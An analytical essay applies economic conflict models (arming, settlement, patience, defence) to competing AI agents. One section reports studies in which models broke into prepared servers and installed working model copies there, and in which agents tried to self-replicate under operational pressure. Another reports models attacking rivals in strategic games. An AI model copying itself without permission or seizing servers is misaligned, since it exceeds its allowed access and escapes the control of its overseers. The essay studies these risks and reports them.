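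In this example, neither side takes more from the other than it loses, on average. The stronger side produces 91 units and expects to end up with 91, while the weaker side produces 9 and expects to end up with 9. Under secure property, each would have had 100. Almost all of the loss falls on the weaker side, which had to put resources into arms just to keep 9 units.

At higher decisiveness, the weaker side runs out of resources. With m = 2 and the same K, it puts all 100 units into arms and wins about 3% of the time. The difference form is even harsher, because the stronger side's odds of winning equal K as long as both sides have enough resources to make their best replies. At k = 0.01, two evenly matched parties with 100 units each can just about do without arms. If one becomes 100 times as good at arming, it spends about 6 units and wins 99% of the time, while the other spends about 93.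 The stronger side's expected income is still 100, while the weaker side's falls from 100 to 1.

A better model would probably also be better at ordinary work. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the same exponent, m/(m + 1), for parties that differ in productivity, but in that case the better producer has the worse odds. If party 1 is K times as good at both fighting and producing, the two effects cancel, and it is in the same position as a party with K times the resources, so the paradox of power applies. At m = 1, a party twice as good at both spends 37.5 on arms, its rival spends 75, and their chances are even.

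Past a factor of three, the rival can't keep up. But a party that is 100 times as good at everything is also well worth robbing. It spends 9 units on arms and wins about 90% of the time. Its rival puts all 100 of its units into arms and still expects to end up with about 905 units, nine times what it could have made by honest work. Better copies can therefore protect their owner fairly well while giving others more reason to attack.

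### Counting claimants

Suppose next that there are n parties, each seeking goods for itself, and that everything they produce goes into one pot. Each has a 1/n chance when all arm equally. The same steps as before give G = m(n − 1)(R − G), or

G = m(n − 1)R / (1 + m(n − 1))

With two claimants, this is the familiar mR/(m + 1). The table shows the share of resources that goes into arms as the number of claimants rises.

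| Independent claimants (n) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |

Each claimant now bears only 1/n of the loss from its own arming, so with ten claimants the other nine bear 90% of it.

*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares this set-up with a contest over a fixed prize. At m = 1 with n parties, each party's payoff is proportional to 1/n when everyone produces, and to 1/n² when they fight over something that already exists. Newcomers do less harm in the first case because each adds some production of its own. The harm from a new AI agent would therefore depend on whether it brings its own server or claims a share of the existing ones.

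The formula does not depend on the number of copies. Suppose two owners hold 500 units of computing power each. At m = 1, they put half of the total into arms and the other 500 units into production. Production stays at 500 units whether each owner runs five copies or five thousand, as long as each owner's copies act as one party. If the same 1,000 units belong to ten agents that each want goods for themselves, only 100 units go into production.

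These figures are probably too bleak for large n, because under the formula every claimant can reach everyone else's goods. Most people live too far from most other people to rob them. It is hard to say how much of this protection agents on one network would have.

### Whether copies act as one

Copies of a model start with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, but they can be given different goals. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to show that it can break down. All the groups ran the same model, apart from an upgrade along the way. If two firms rent the same model to trade against each other, its copies will also be on opposite sides, and they count as two claimants.

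Identical instructions don't guarantee that copies of an agent count as one claimant. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each new copy received the original prompt along with the weights, so every copy had the same task. If the prompt had been "earn as much as possible for your own account," each copy would have had a different goal, because "your" would have referred to a different account. Copies count as one claimant when their goal is an outcome that any of them could bring about, such as a larger balance in one shared account.

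Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model that helps show how much this matters. Groups of individuals first fight over a fixed prize, and each individual pays for its own contribution to its group's fighting. The members of the winning group then fight one another over the spoils. The table applies their formulas to ten agents and a prize of 100, with m = 1, and adds two cases in which no one fights over the spoils.

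| How the ten agents are organised | Spent between groups | Spent inside the winning group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent claimants | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Two groups of five that fight over the spoils | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Two groups of five with a binding equal split | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two groups of five copies, each group with one goal | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Groups with a binding split waste little on fighting because their members free ride. A member who puts in extra effort gets only a fifth of what that effort wins, so it leaves the fighting to its comrades, and members of the other group do the same. Copies with one goal have no reason to hold back. They waste less than ten separate claimants would, because they don't fight one another, but they put five times as much into fighting as selfish allies who have agreed how to share.

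In Hausken's 2006 model, free riding protected anarchy, which could survive a decisiveness above one. Copies that share a goal therefore lose this protection. It was only partial even in the model, where the balance gets easier to upset and fewer groups can survive as decisiveness rises.

In his model, the number of groups rises with the cost of fighting. If AI makes fighting cheaper, the model points towards fewer and presumably larger groups. With fewer claimants, a smaller share of resources would go to arms, but control would be more concentrated.

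Groups can also split. When members fight over the spoils, each of the ten agents expects 1.8 units. If one leaves its group and fights alone while the others stay in theirs, it no longer has to share, so it fights much harder. It wins 94% of the time and expects 89 units. Others would soon do the same, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat such breakaways as the main threat to any group. Copies that truly shared a goal would have no reason to leave. But if further training or a stray instruction gave one copy its own goal, it would have a strong incentive to leave, and it would already know how the others work.

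### Copying without permission

So far an owner has decided how many copies run. If agents could copy themselves, nobody would have to approve each new copy, and tests suggest that they are gaining this ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, shows that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though in controlled, simplified environments. Five leading models tested on *RepliBench*, the institute's set of 86 replication tasks, could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long.

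Air and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, in which a model breaks into a server and sets up a working copy of itself or another model there. Anthropic's best public model as of May 2025 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and its successor from February 2026 succeeded in 81%, excluding runs in which the model refused. Both installed a different, freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. Given a single prompt, a small open model did copy itself, spreading through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

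The researchers built the target servers to be easy to break into, with none of the usual defences, and told the models where to find them. They think finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors would be the main obstacle in practice. An ordinary office machine can't run a model of this size.

Small models could loosen that limit. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 warning that cheap, freely available small models might be months away from spreading across gadgets such as smart TVs. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's tests, which left out some security steps. Models with under 30 billion parameters, a measure of size, struggled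 to finish it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

An agent that can copy itself may not try to. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which put 21 agents into realistic working environments, found that the risk of self-replication was widespread and depended heavily on context. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. The two findings are compatible if agents copy themselves to get through their workload rather than for the sake of spreading.

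Using a hijacked TV box to attack has almost no opportunity cost, because somebody else pays for the electricity and the box could earn next to nothing by honest work. However, each box is a weak fighter. In the model, one operator who controls a million boxes is a single claimant with a lot of poor hardware. A thousand people who each launch their own swarm against the same targets would be a thousand claimants, and at m = 1 they would put 99.9% of their resources into arms.

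## When losing a fight costs no lives

A defeated AI agent can restart from a backup for little more than the cost of running another copy, whereas a defeated army has to replace its dead soldiers. In the economic models, armed parties settle mainly to avoid the damage from fighting, so they would have less reason to settle if defeat did less damage.

### Why armed parties usually settle

Most wars end in some division of whatever the parties were fighting over. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks why they don't agree on that division beforehand, and summarises three answers from the political scientist James Fearon. The parties may be unable to divide what they want. A party that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't demand more later. Or the parties may disagree about who would win.

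Garfinkel and Skaperdas add the choice between settling and fighting to the guns-and-butter model by splitting it into two stages. First, each party chooses how much to arm. Then they divide the goods if both agree on a settlement. If either refuses, they fight, and the winner takes the surviving share, φ, which is the fraction of the goods left after the fight.

Suppose each party has put 50 of its 100 units into arms, so the pot is 100. If φ is 0.6, a fight leaves 60 units, and each side expects 30. Each will accept any deal that gives it at least 30, so many splits of the pot are acceptable to both. If φ is 0.99, each side insists on at least 49.5, so both will accept only a nearly even split.

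This leaves little room for error. Suppose each party believes it has a 60% chance of winning. At φ = 0.6, each demands only 36 units and they can easily settle. At φ = 0.9, each demands 54, which adds up to more than the pot, so they fight. In general, risk-neutral parties that put their own chances at q₁ and q₂ can settle only if

φ(q₁ + q₂) ≤ 1

At φ = 0.5, they can settle even if both are certain of winning.

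### How damage limits arming

A common assumption about armed settlements is that each party gets what it would expect from a fight, plus half of what the two save by not fighting. Party 1's share of the goods is then

φp₁ + ½(1 − φ)

which is a weighted average of its chance of winning and an even split. The more a fight would destroy, the closer the deal is to an even split and the less arms matter.

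When both sides hold G, an extra unit of arms raises party 1's chance of winning by m/(4G), as before, but raises its share by only φ times that. With a pot of 2(R − G), the gain is φm(R − G)/(2G). The cost is still ½, so

G = φmR/(φm + 1)

The table shows what each party spends on arms when R = 100.

| Surviving share (φ) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
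| 0.9 | 31 | 47 | 64 |
| 1 | 33 | 50 | 67 |

Nobody fights in any of these cases, and each party consumes whatever it doesn't spend on arms. At m = 1, each consumes 67 units when a fight would destroy half the goods, but only 50 when it would destroy nothing. So if AI agents can fight without destroying much, they will spend more on arms even when they settle peacefully.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) used 75 years of data on many countries and found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it in the long run. But the theory it tested is that arms deter war by increasing the losses war would cause, and arms that destroy very little might not do that.

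How φ affects arming also depends on the bargaining rule. If the parties divide the goods according to their odds of winning, party 1's share is p₁ regardless of how destructive a fight would be. Each party then arms as heavily as in the baseline model, whatever the value of φ. The prospect of damage no longer limits how much they arm, although settling still spares them that damage.

It isn't clear which rule AI agents would use to divide the savings. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that several models in which parties take turns making offers lead to an equal split, so agents that haggle might also split the savings equally.

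Some rules for dividing a disputed resource waste less than others. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compared three rules and found that evenly matched parties do best under "equal sacrifice", where each gives up the same amount from the most it could have got. This rule gives the least weight to threats, so norms against threats can save resources. The three rules give different results only in models richer than the simple one above. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, some rules can support peace without any arms if the gains from trade are large.

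But a norm only works if nobody would rather fight than follow it. Suppose two unarmed agents agree to split everything equally, whatever arms either of them later builds. Under the ratio form, an agent that builds a single unit of arms can still win the whole pot of 199 by fighting, but only a fraction φ of the pot survives the fight. At φ = 0.4 the agent gets about 80, less than the 99.5 it would get by following the norm, but at φ = 0.9 it gets about 179. The norm therefore holds only if fighting destroys at least half of the goods.

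### What an agent loses in defeat

An agent that loses no lives can still lose a good deal else.

| What the agent loses | Does a backup restore it? |
|---|---|
| Running time | No, the missed work is gone |
| Memory and state | Yes, up to the last backup, if the attacker hasn't deleted it |
| Credentials | Partly: the agent has its passwords again, but so does the thief |
| Reputation | No, because other parties keep their own records |
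| Its operator's money | No |
| Hardware | No, and the backup needs a machine to run on |

Some of these losses, such as downtime and wrecked machines, lower φ because nobody gains from them, but stolen money and captured processors don't, because they go to the winner. φ might therefore be close to 1 for a theft of funds and much lower for a fight over a data centre, especially if the loser can blow it up, as Guive Assadi suggested.

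Being able to destroy the contested goods could leave both sides better off. Suppose owners rig their machines so that φ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With m = 1 and an equal split of the savings, each side's arms fall from 47 to 33 and its consumption rises from 53 to 67. But if the two sides fail to settle, half the goods are destroyed.

Deaths are better treated as a separate loss from fighting than as part of φ, because dead soldiers usually aren't part of the prize. If this loss is the same for both sides, it gives both more reason to settle but doesn't change the terms of the settlement, since it weakens each side's threat by the same amount. Removing it therefore leaves their arms unchanged. The heavier arming in the table comes from goods that survive a fight, and sparing lives adds to it only if it also spares goods.

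If only one side has lives to lose, that side gets a worse settlement. With m = 1 and φ = 0.9, two equal parties would settle for 53 units each. If in a fight a human party would also lose lives that it values at 40 units, and an AI party would lose nothing extra, the human party gets 33 and the AI party gets 73. The AI party gets more because it has less to lose from a fight, even though it has no more arms than before.

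### Whether AI agents avoid risk

Risk aversion is a second reason to settle, and it applies even if fighting destroys nothing. Most people would rather have 50 units for certain than an even chance of 100. Suppose a party's satisfaction is the square root of what it gets. An even chance of 100 then gives it an expected satisfaction of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as a certain 25. Two such parties would accept any deal that gives each at least 25.

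Current AI models seem to have less of this caution than older ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which resembles an evenly matched fight in which the winner takes everything. They varied the guaranteed amount to find where each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model switches between 9 and 10, which they record as 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1. In a related test of OpenAI models, the older GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6. The researchers think newer models appear risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value of each option and pick the larger one.

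Five of the nine models behaved differently depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at 9.6 when playing for itself but at 7.8 when playing for a person. Opus 5's switching point dropped to 8.0 when it played for a person. If this carries over to real disputes, an agent pursuing its own goals would settle less readily than one acting for a human owner.

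Higher stakes also made some models more cautious. When a gamble's average payoff was $10, Opus 5 would give up about 5% of it for a guaranteed payment, and GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing. At $10 million, Opus 5 would give up about 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. When the tokens determined how many extra processor cores a model would get, Opus 5 became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose, so models don't always become risk-neutral as they advance.

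*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since most of its models chose a sure option over a gamble with the same expected value. But even a slight preference could produce this result, because a risk-neutral agent would have no reason to favor either option. The study also found little loss aversion. People weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, while the estimates for the models ranged from 0.9 to 1.6 times. An agent might therefore be more willing than a person to gamble with what it already has.

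All of this evidence comes from simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they warn that a model's answers may not predict how it acts as an agent during a task.

Even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to settle if it needs several things at once. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a war that leaves the winner with too much land for its workers and the loser with too little. The same could happen with processors and electricity. Suppose two agents have equal, secure supplies of electricity and contest 100 processors, and each agent's output rises with the square root of its processors. Splitting the processors evenly gives each agent an output of about 7.1, while fighting for all 100 at even odds gives each an expected output of 5. Settling therefore yields about 40% more expected output, even though fighting destroys nothing.

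### Evidence from drones

Remote warfare offers the closest real evidence on what happens when one side stops risking its soldiers' lives. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 military officers, most of them American, whether they would attack a chemical weapons plant. Every version of the scenario gave the same odds of success and of enemy attack. Only 8% would have sent ground troops and 31% a crewed bomber, but 63% would have sent drones.

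The public was less consistent. In a survey of 303 Americans, support was between 52% and 61% for all three, and the differences were not significant. In a second survey of 1,609 people, drones got the most approval, but people preferred troops to drones when only the troops were likely to succeed.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that such surveys overstate the effect, because leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in most danger. When they told people that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, the extra support for drone attacks disappeared. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) similarly found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention. The officers are probably a better guide to AI agents, which don't answer to voters, but each group had only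 about 26 officers.

Drones may also make fights less likely to grow. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later and a pilot died, Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and announced sanctions. In *Wargame of Drones* (2018), Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to the loss of an American aircraft, and they showed more restraint when it was a drone. The paper concludes that drones lead countries to use force more often but make them less likely to escalate.

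Drones have worse effects in civil wars. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that drones help rebels start wars, let foreign governments join in without risking their own troops, and make quick victories harder. They also give exceptions, such as Azerbaijan's rapid gains against Armenia. Besides being safe for their operators, drones are cheap and good at surveillance, so these cases can't show how much of the effect comes from saving lives.

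Drones are also an imperfect analogy for AI agents because people still order drone attacks, and their countries still have cities and soldiers to lose. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons matter most when one state is far stronger than the other, and change little between equals that can still do each other heavy damage. AI agents with no people or valuable hardware at risk might not be restrained by the threat of such damage.

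Gartzke expects that when fighting puts fewer lives at risk, it will happen more often but settle fewer disputes. A battle between robots shows which side has the better machines, but not how much either side is willing to suffer, so the loser may try again. Gartzke also fears that attackers will target civilians, because destroying machines doesn't hurt enough to force concessions. Similarly, someone trying to coerce an AI agent's owner would have little reason to attack copies the owner can restart, and more reason to threaten the owner's money or the people who depend on the system.

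## Whether patience protects property

An AI agent that can restart after a defeat can also retaliate, which gives others a reason not to attack it. The baseline model leaves this out because it has only one round. When the same parties meet repeatedly, their choices also depend on how much they care about later rounds, which economists call the shadow of the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the weight a party gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current round's. At δ = 0.9, 100 units in the next round are worth 90 now.

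In some models, patience makes parties more peaceful, because cheating today would ruin a profitable peace. In others, it makes them more willing to fight, because one victory could save them from ever paying for arms again.

### Patience as a reason to keep a treaty

In the baseline model, with R = 100 and m = 1, two unarmed parties consume 100 each, and one that cheats by arming alone takes almost the whole pot of 200. If both sides respond to any cheating by permanently arming as they would in a one-round game, each then consumes 50 per round. Cheating therefore gains almost 100 once and loses 50 in every later round.

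For any m, each party gets R per round while the treaty lasts and R/(m + 1) per round after it collapses. Peace forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). The treaty holds if this is at least as much as a cheater would get:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ 2R + [δ/(1 − δ)] × R/(m + 1)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/R and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (1 + m)/(1 + 2m)

So δ must be at least 2/3 when m = 1, and at least 3/4 when m = 0.5. The treaty is easier to keep when conflict is more decisive (higher m). A cheater takes everything from an unarmed rival at any m, but the arms race that follows uses up more resources when m is high.

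Less patient parties can still agree to limit their arms. Under the earlier treaty of 10 units each, cheating gains about 31 units once and loses 40 in each later round, so the treaty holds if δ is at least 0.43. The table shows the smallest arsenals that two parties can agree on without either wanting to cheat, again with R = 100 and m = 1.

| Discount factor (δ) | Arms held by each party | Left for each to consume |
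|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 94 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 100 |

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, reach the same threshold of 2/3 for two parties that contest a fixed prize and destroy nothing by fighting. They assume that diplomacy always finds the best available arrangement. This is generous because permanent arming is also an equilibrium at every level of patience, since each side will arm if it expects the other to.

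The treaty relies on the threat that both sides will arm forever if either one cheats. But once somebody has cheated, both would do better to forgive and start again. If they expect forgiveness, the threat won't deter anyone. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, note that many strategies that rely on such threats fail if the parties can renegotiate.

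### Patience as a reason to fight

Garfinkel and Skaperdas get the opposite result from a model with two periods. In each period the parties arm, then either divide a fixed prize of 2R or fight over it. If they settle in the first period, they have to arm again in the second. If they fight, the winner takes what survives of both periods' prizes and never has to arm again, because the loser is gone.

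With evenly matched parties that split the savings from peace equally, war beats settlement if

φ > (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2)

where φ is again the surviving share. At m = 1, the threshold is about 0.86 when δ = 0.5 and 0.80 when δ = 1. More patient parties therefore accept more destruction.

The parties have already bought their first-period arms, so these don't affect the choice between settling and fighting. If R = 100, m = 1 and φ = 0.9, settling gives each party 100 now and 55 later, because each spends 45 on arms in the second period. Fighting gives each an even chance of 180 in both periods, an average of 90 in each. Each party therefore expects 10 less now and 35 more later from fighting, so they fight if δ is above about 0.29.

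A longer future strengthens the effect. McBride and Skaperdas extend the contest indefinitely and assume that a war damages only the goods at stake in the round when it happens. When m = 1, their formula implies that the parties fight at any δ above about 0.44, even if war destroys half of that round's goods. Two agents with δ = 0.7 could therefore keep a disarmament treaty in the repeated game but go to war in this model.

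Patience can be wasteful even without a war. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) find in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* that waste rises with how much the parties value the future and how fast their resources can grow. Growth could matter a lot for AI agents if the computing power they compete for keeps expanding. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends on arms when φ is 0.5.

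Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, and found conditions under which neither ever attacks. But this peace depends on deterrence, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that giving more weight to the future can increase the incentive to arm in Powell's model too.

The same logic applies to lawsuits. A company that settles out of court may attract more claims, while winning in court strengthens its position in later disputes, so a patient company has more reason to pay for a trial. McBride and Skaperdas also point to the end of the Second World War, when the Allies pressed on for total victory, partly to prevent another German comeback like the one after the First World War.

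Trade can discourage fighting. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) presents a model in which war ends trade between the parties, so they have more to lose by fighting if they make different things. When the gains from trade are large enough, peace can be stable even if war is only moderately destructive. Two agents built on the same AI model might gain little from trade if they can do all the same jobs, though they could still have reasons to trade if they controlled different resources.

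### Whether one victory ends the contest

The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens to the loser. In the treaty model, the loser gives up one round's goods but keeps its resources, so it can arm in the next round. In the war model, the loser never returns, so nobody is left to punish the winner. Patience therefore protects property when cheating starts a long and damaging rivalry, but it encourages attack when winning ends the rivalry.

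People in laboratory experiments respond to this difference. McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round. If both chose to split, each received 20 points per round after paying for "enforcement". If either chose to fight, a coin flip picked a winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round. The other player lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards. A computer decided at random whether each game continued.

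Fighting had the higher average payoff when the chance of another round was above one in three. The students chose to fight 27% of the time when there was no second round, 63% when the chance of another round was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%. Because one player alone could force a fight, only 8% of pairs settled in the longest games, compared with 51% in the one-round games.

A few years earlier, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* used the same three probabilities in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. In that game, players could respond to cheating in later rounds, and a longer future made them significantly less opportunistic.

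It is less clear what would count as eliminating an AI agent. A backup with no money or processors can't contest anything, but an agent whose owner can rent new servers might return the same day. War can also be worthwhile even if the loser survives. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that their result holds in richer models as long as defeat leaves the loser much weaker than the winner.

The treaty model can include both possibilities. Suppose a surprise attack has a chance x of removing the victim permanently, after which the attacker also controls the victim's resources and produces 2R per round. If the victim survives, both sides arm forever as before. The treaty then holds if

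δ ≥ (1 + m)/[(1 + 2m)(1 − x)]

At m = 1, a 10% chance of elimination raises the required δ from 0.67 to 0.74, and a 20% chance raises it to 0.83. If the chance is above one in three, no amount of patience is enough.

Now suppose instead that the victim always comes back, but only after k rounds. The attacker enjoys 2R per round until then, and both sides arm once the victim returns with its old resources. At m = 1, the treaty holds if

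δ^k ≥ 2/3

A patient enough agent will keep the treaty however long its victim is absent. If the absence lasts ten rounds, the agent's discount factor δ must be at least 0.96. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year would keep the treaty if it expected its victim to return within about eight years.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues find a similar contrast in a model where the winner of a war sometimes gets the chance to pay a fee to eliminate the loser. If elimination is permanent, very patient parties can't avoid war, because the winner pays the fee once and benefits forever. If the loser eventually recovers, peace may last, or the parties may cycle through peace, war, temporary defeat and recovery. One of their historical examples is Napoleon, who went into exile on Elba in 1814 and then came back.

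Backups therefore make patience more likely to protect property, provided that a defeated agent can also get hardware to run on. An attacker that could find every backup, or cut its rival off from every supplier of computing power, would face the incentives of the war model.

### How patient an AI agent is

An agent's discount factor combines its willingness to wait for a reward with its chance of still being around to collect it. Researchers have mostly measured willingness to wait. The usual method, described in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), is to offer a model pairs of rewards with different delays and fit a discount function to its choices.

 

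AI models may not discount future rewards in any stable way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, for sums of roughly $25 to $85. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

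Some answers may also reflect human habits in the training data. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its choice on how people usually behave, including their particular impatience about the near future. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but an agent that did imitate this impatience would need a higher δ to keep the disarmament treaty. If it discounted everything after the current round by an extra 30%, the δ required at m = 1 would rise from 0.67 to about 0.74.

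An agent that works for someone else should act on that person's patience rather than its own. *EconEvals* (2025) comes closer to this case by asking models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum paid one month to five years later. If a model's choices are consistent enough, the test converts them into an annual interest rate.

Ordinary interest rates would rarely be high enough to break the treaty. At 10% a year, the discount factor δ is 0.91 if a round lasts a year and 0.9997 if it lasts a day. With yearly rounds, δ falls below 2/3 only if the rate exceeds 50%. But a round lasts until the victim can respond, so the threat of retaliation would deter an agent much less if its thefts could go unnoticed for years.

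Replacement could matter more because, as McBride and Skaperdas point out, δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues. A perfectly patient agent with a 40% chance of being shut down before the next round has a δ of 0.6, which is too low for full disarmament at m = 1. The threshold of 2/3 corresponds to an expected three rounds, including the current one.

But replacing a model doesn't necessarily change who benefits from the wealth it manages. An agent that wants its owner's bank balance to grow loses nothing when a newer model takes over the account. An agent with goals its successor won't share has less reason to protect a future it won't control, and less reason to start a war for savings its successor would enjoy. Frequent replacement of such agents would therefore weaken both disarmament treaties and the incentive to eliminate rivals.

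Many agents exist only for a single task, which creates another problem if everyone knows when the task ends. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat then. Because they will cheat in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. An owner who will send other agents to deal with the same parties can avoid the problem, but only if each agent takes those later dealings into account.

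### What language models did when they knew the end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how language models respond to a known ending. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. An agent did best by attacking a passive rival, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while passive. The agents didn't know that the game would otherwise stop after ten rounds.

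Three variations each changed one feature. One added a third agent, one told the agents there were exactly ten rounds, and one let them exchange non-binding public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

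| Version of the game | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Three agents | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81 |
| Known end after ten rounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

Telling the agents how many rounds the game would last had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but with a known ending it always ended up in a war. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first round. Some agents explicitly used backward induction in their private notes, reasoning from the last round back to the first.

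That reasoning may have been too quick, perhaps because the models recognised a textbook problem and applied the textbook answer. The prompt ranked the outcomes but gave no numbers, and an attack ended the game. If each peaceful round was worth nearly as much as a successful surprise attack, an agent could do better by waiting, even if it knew when the game would end.

The effect of a third agent fits the treaty model. With n claimants and m = 1, a cheater takes n shares at once, and after the treaty collapses each party gets only R/n per round. Disarmament then requires

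δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

which is 2/3 for two claimants, 3/4 for three and 0.99 for a hundred. In the experiment, 51 of the 65 wars among three agents had more than one attacker.

Messages helped even though agents could break their promises. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. In this version, 27 of the 34 wars had only one attacker, so messages worked better at calming mutual fear than at stopping an agent determined to strike.

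The basic game gives only weak evidence about patience, because 51 of its 52 wars started in the first round, before the agents had any history together. It also resembles the war model more than the treaty model, since nobody can retaliate after an attack. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which play continued after cheating. The agents could send messages and didn't know that the game would last 15 rounds. They cooperated about 89–95% of the time, through to the final round. With that game's payoffs, permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the chance to retaliate may explain only part of the gap in cooperation.

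## How hard digital assets are to defend

Treaties and the threat of retaliation restrain only parties that expect to be around for the consequences, but good defences also work against a thief who doesn't. The baseline model leaves out such defences because it assumes arms work equally well for attack and defence, so nobody can protect themselves without becoming more dangerous to others.

Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) distinguishes offensive weapons from fortifications, which protect their owner's property but can't take anyone else's. Their model has a "nonaggressive equilibrium", where nobody buys weapons and all property is fully secure, if attack is weak enough relative to defence.

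### The price of full security

A simplified version has one holder and one attacker. The holder owns an asset worth V and spends h on fortifying it. The attacker sees h and then spends g on attack. The holder keeps the share

h/(h + θg)

where θ is offence effectiveness, or how much defence one unit of attack offsets. At θ = 2, a dollar of attack offsets two dollars of defence. The attacker takes the rest of the asset and pays for the attack, so it expects

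V × θg/(h + θg) − g

The first dollar of attack brings in about θV/h dollars, and later dollars bring in less. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is, so attack stops once

h ≥ θV

Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, reaches the same threshold for a fortified border between two states.

Below the threshold, the attacker keeps spending until one more dollar brings in exactly a dollar, which happens when (h + θg)² = θVh. The holder then keeps the share √(h/(θV)) and ends up with

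V√(h/(θV)) − h

When θ is above 1/2, this is largest at h = V/(4θ), which is below the threshold θV. The holder spends that amount, keeps the share 1/(2θ) and accepts losing the rest, because more defence would cost more than it saves. When θ is 1/2 or less, each dollar of defence saves at least a dollar up to the threshold, so the holder spends θV and nobody attacks. The table shows the results for an asset worth 100.

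| Offence effectiveness (θ) | Holder spends | Attacker spends | Holder keeps | Holder has left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
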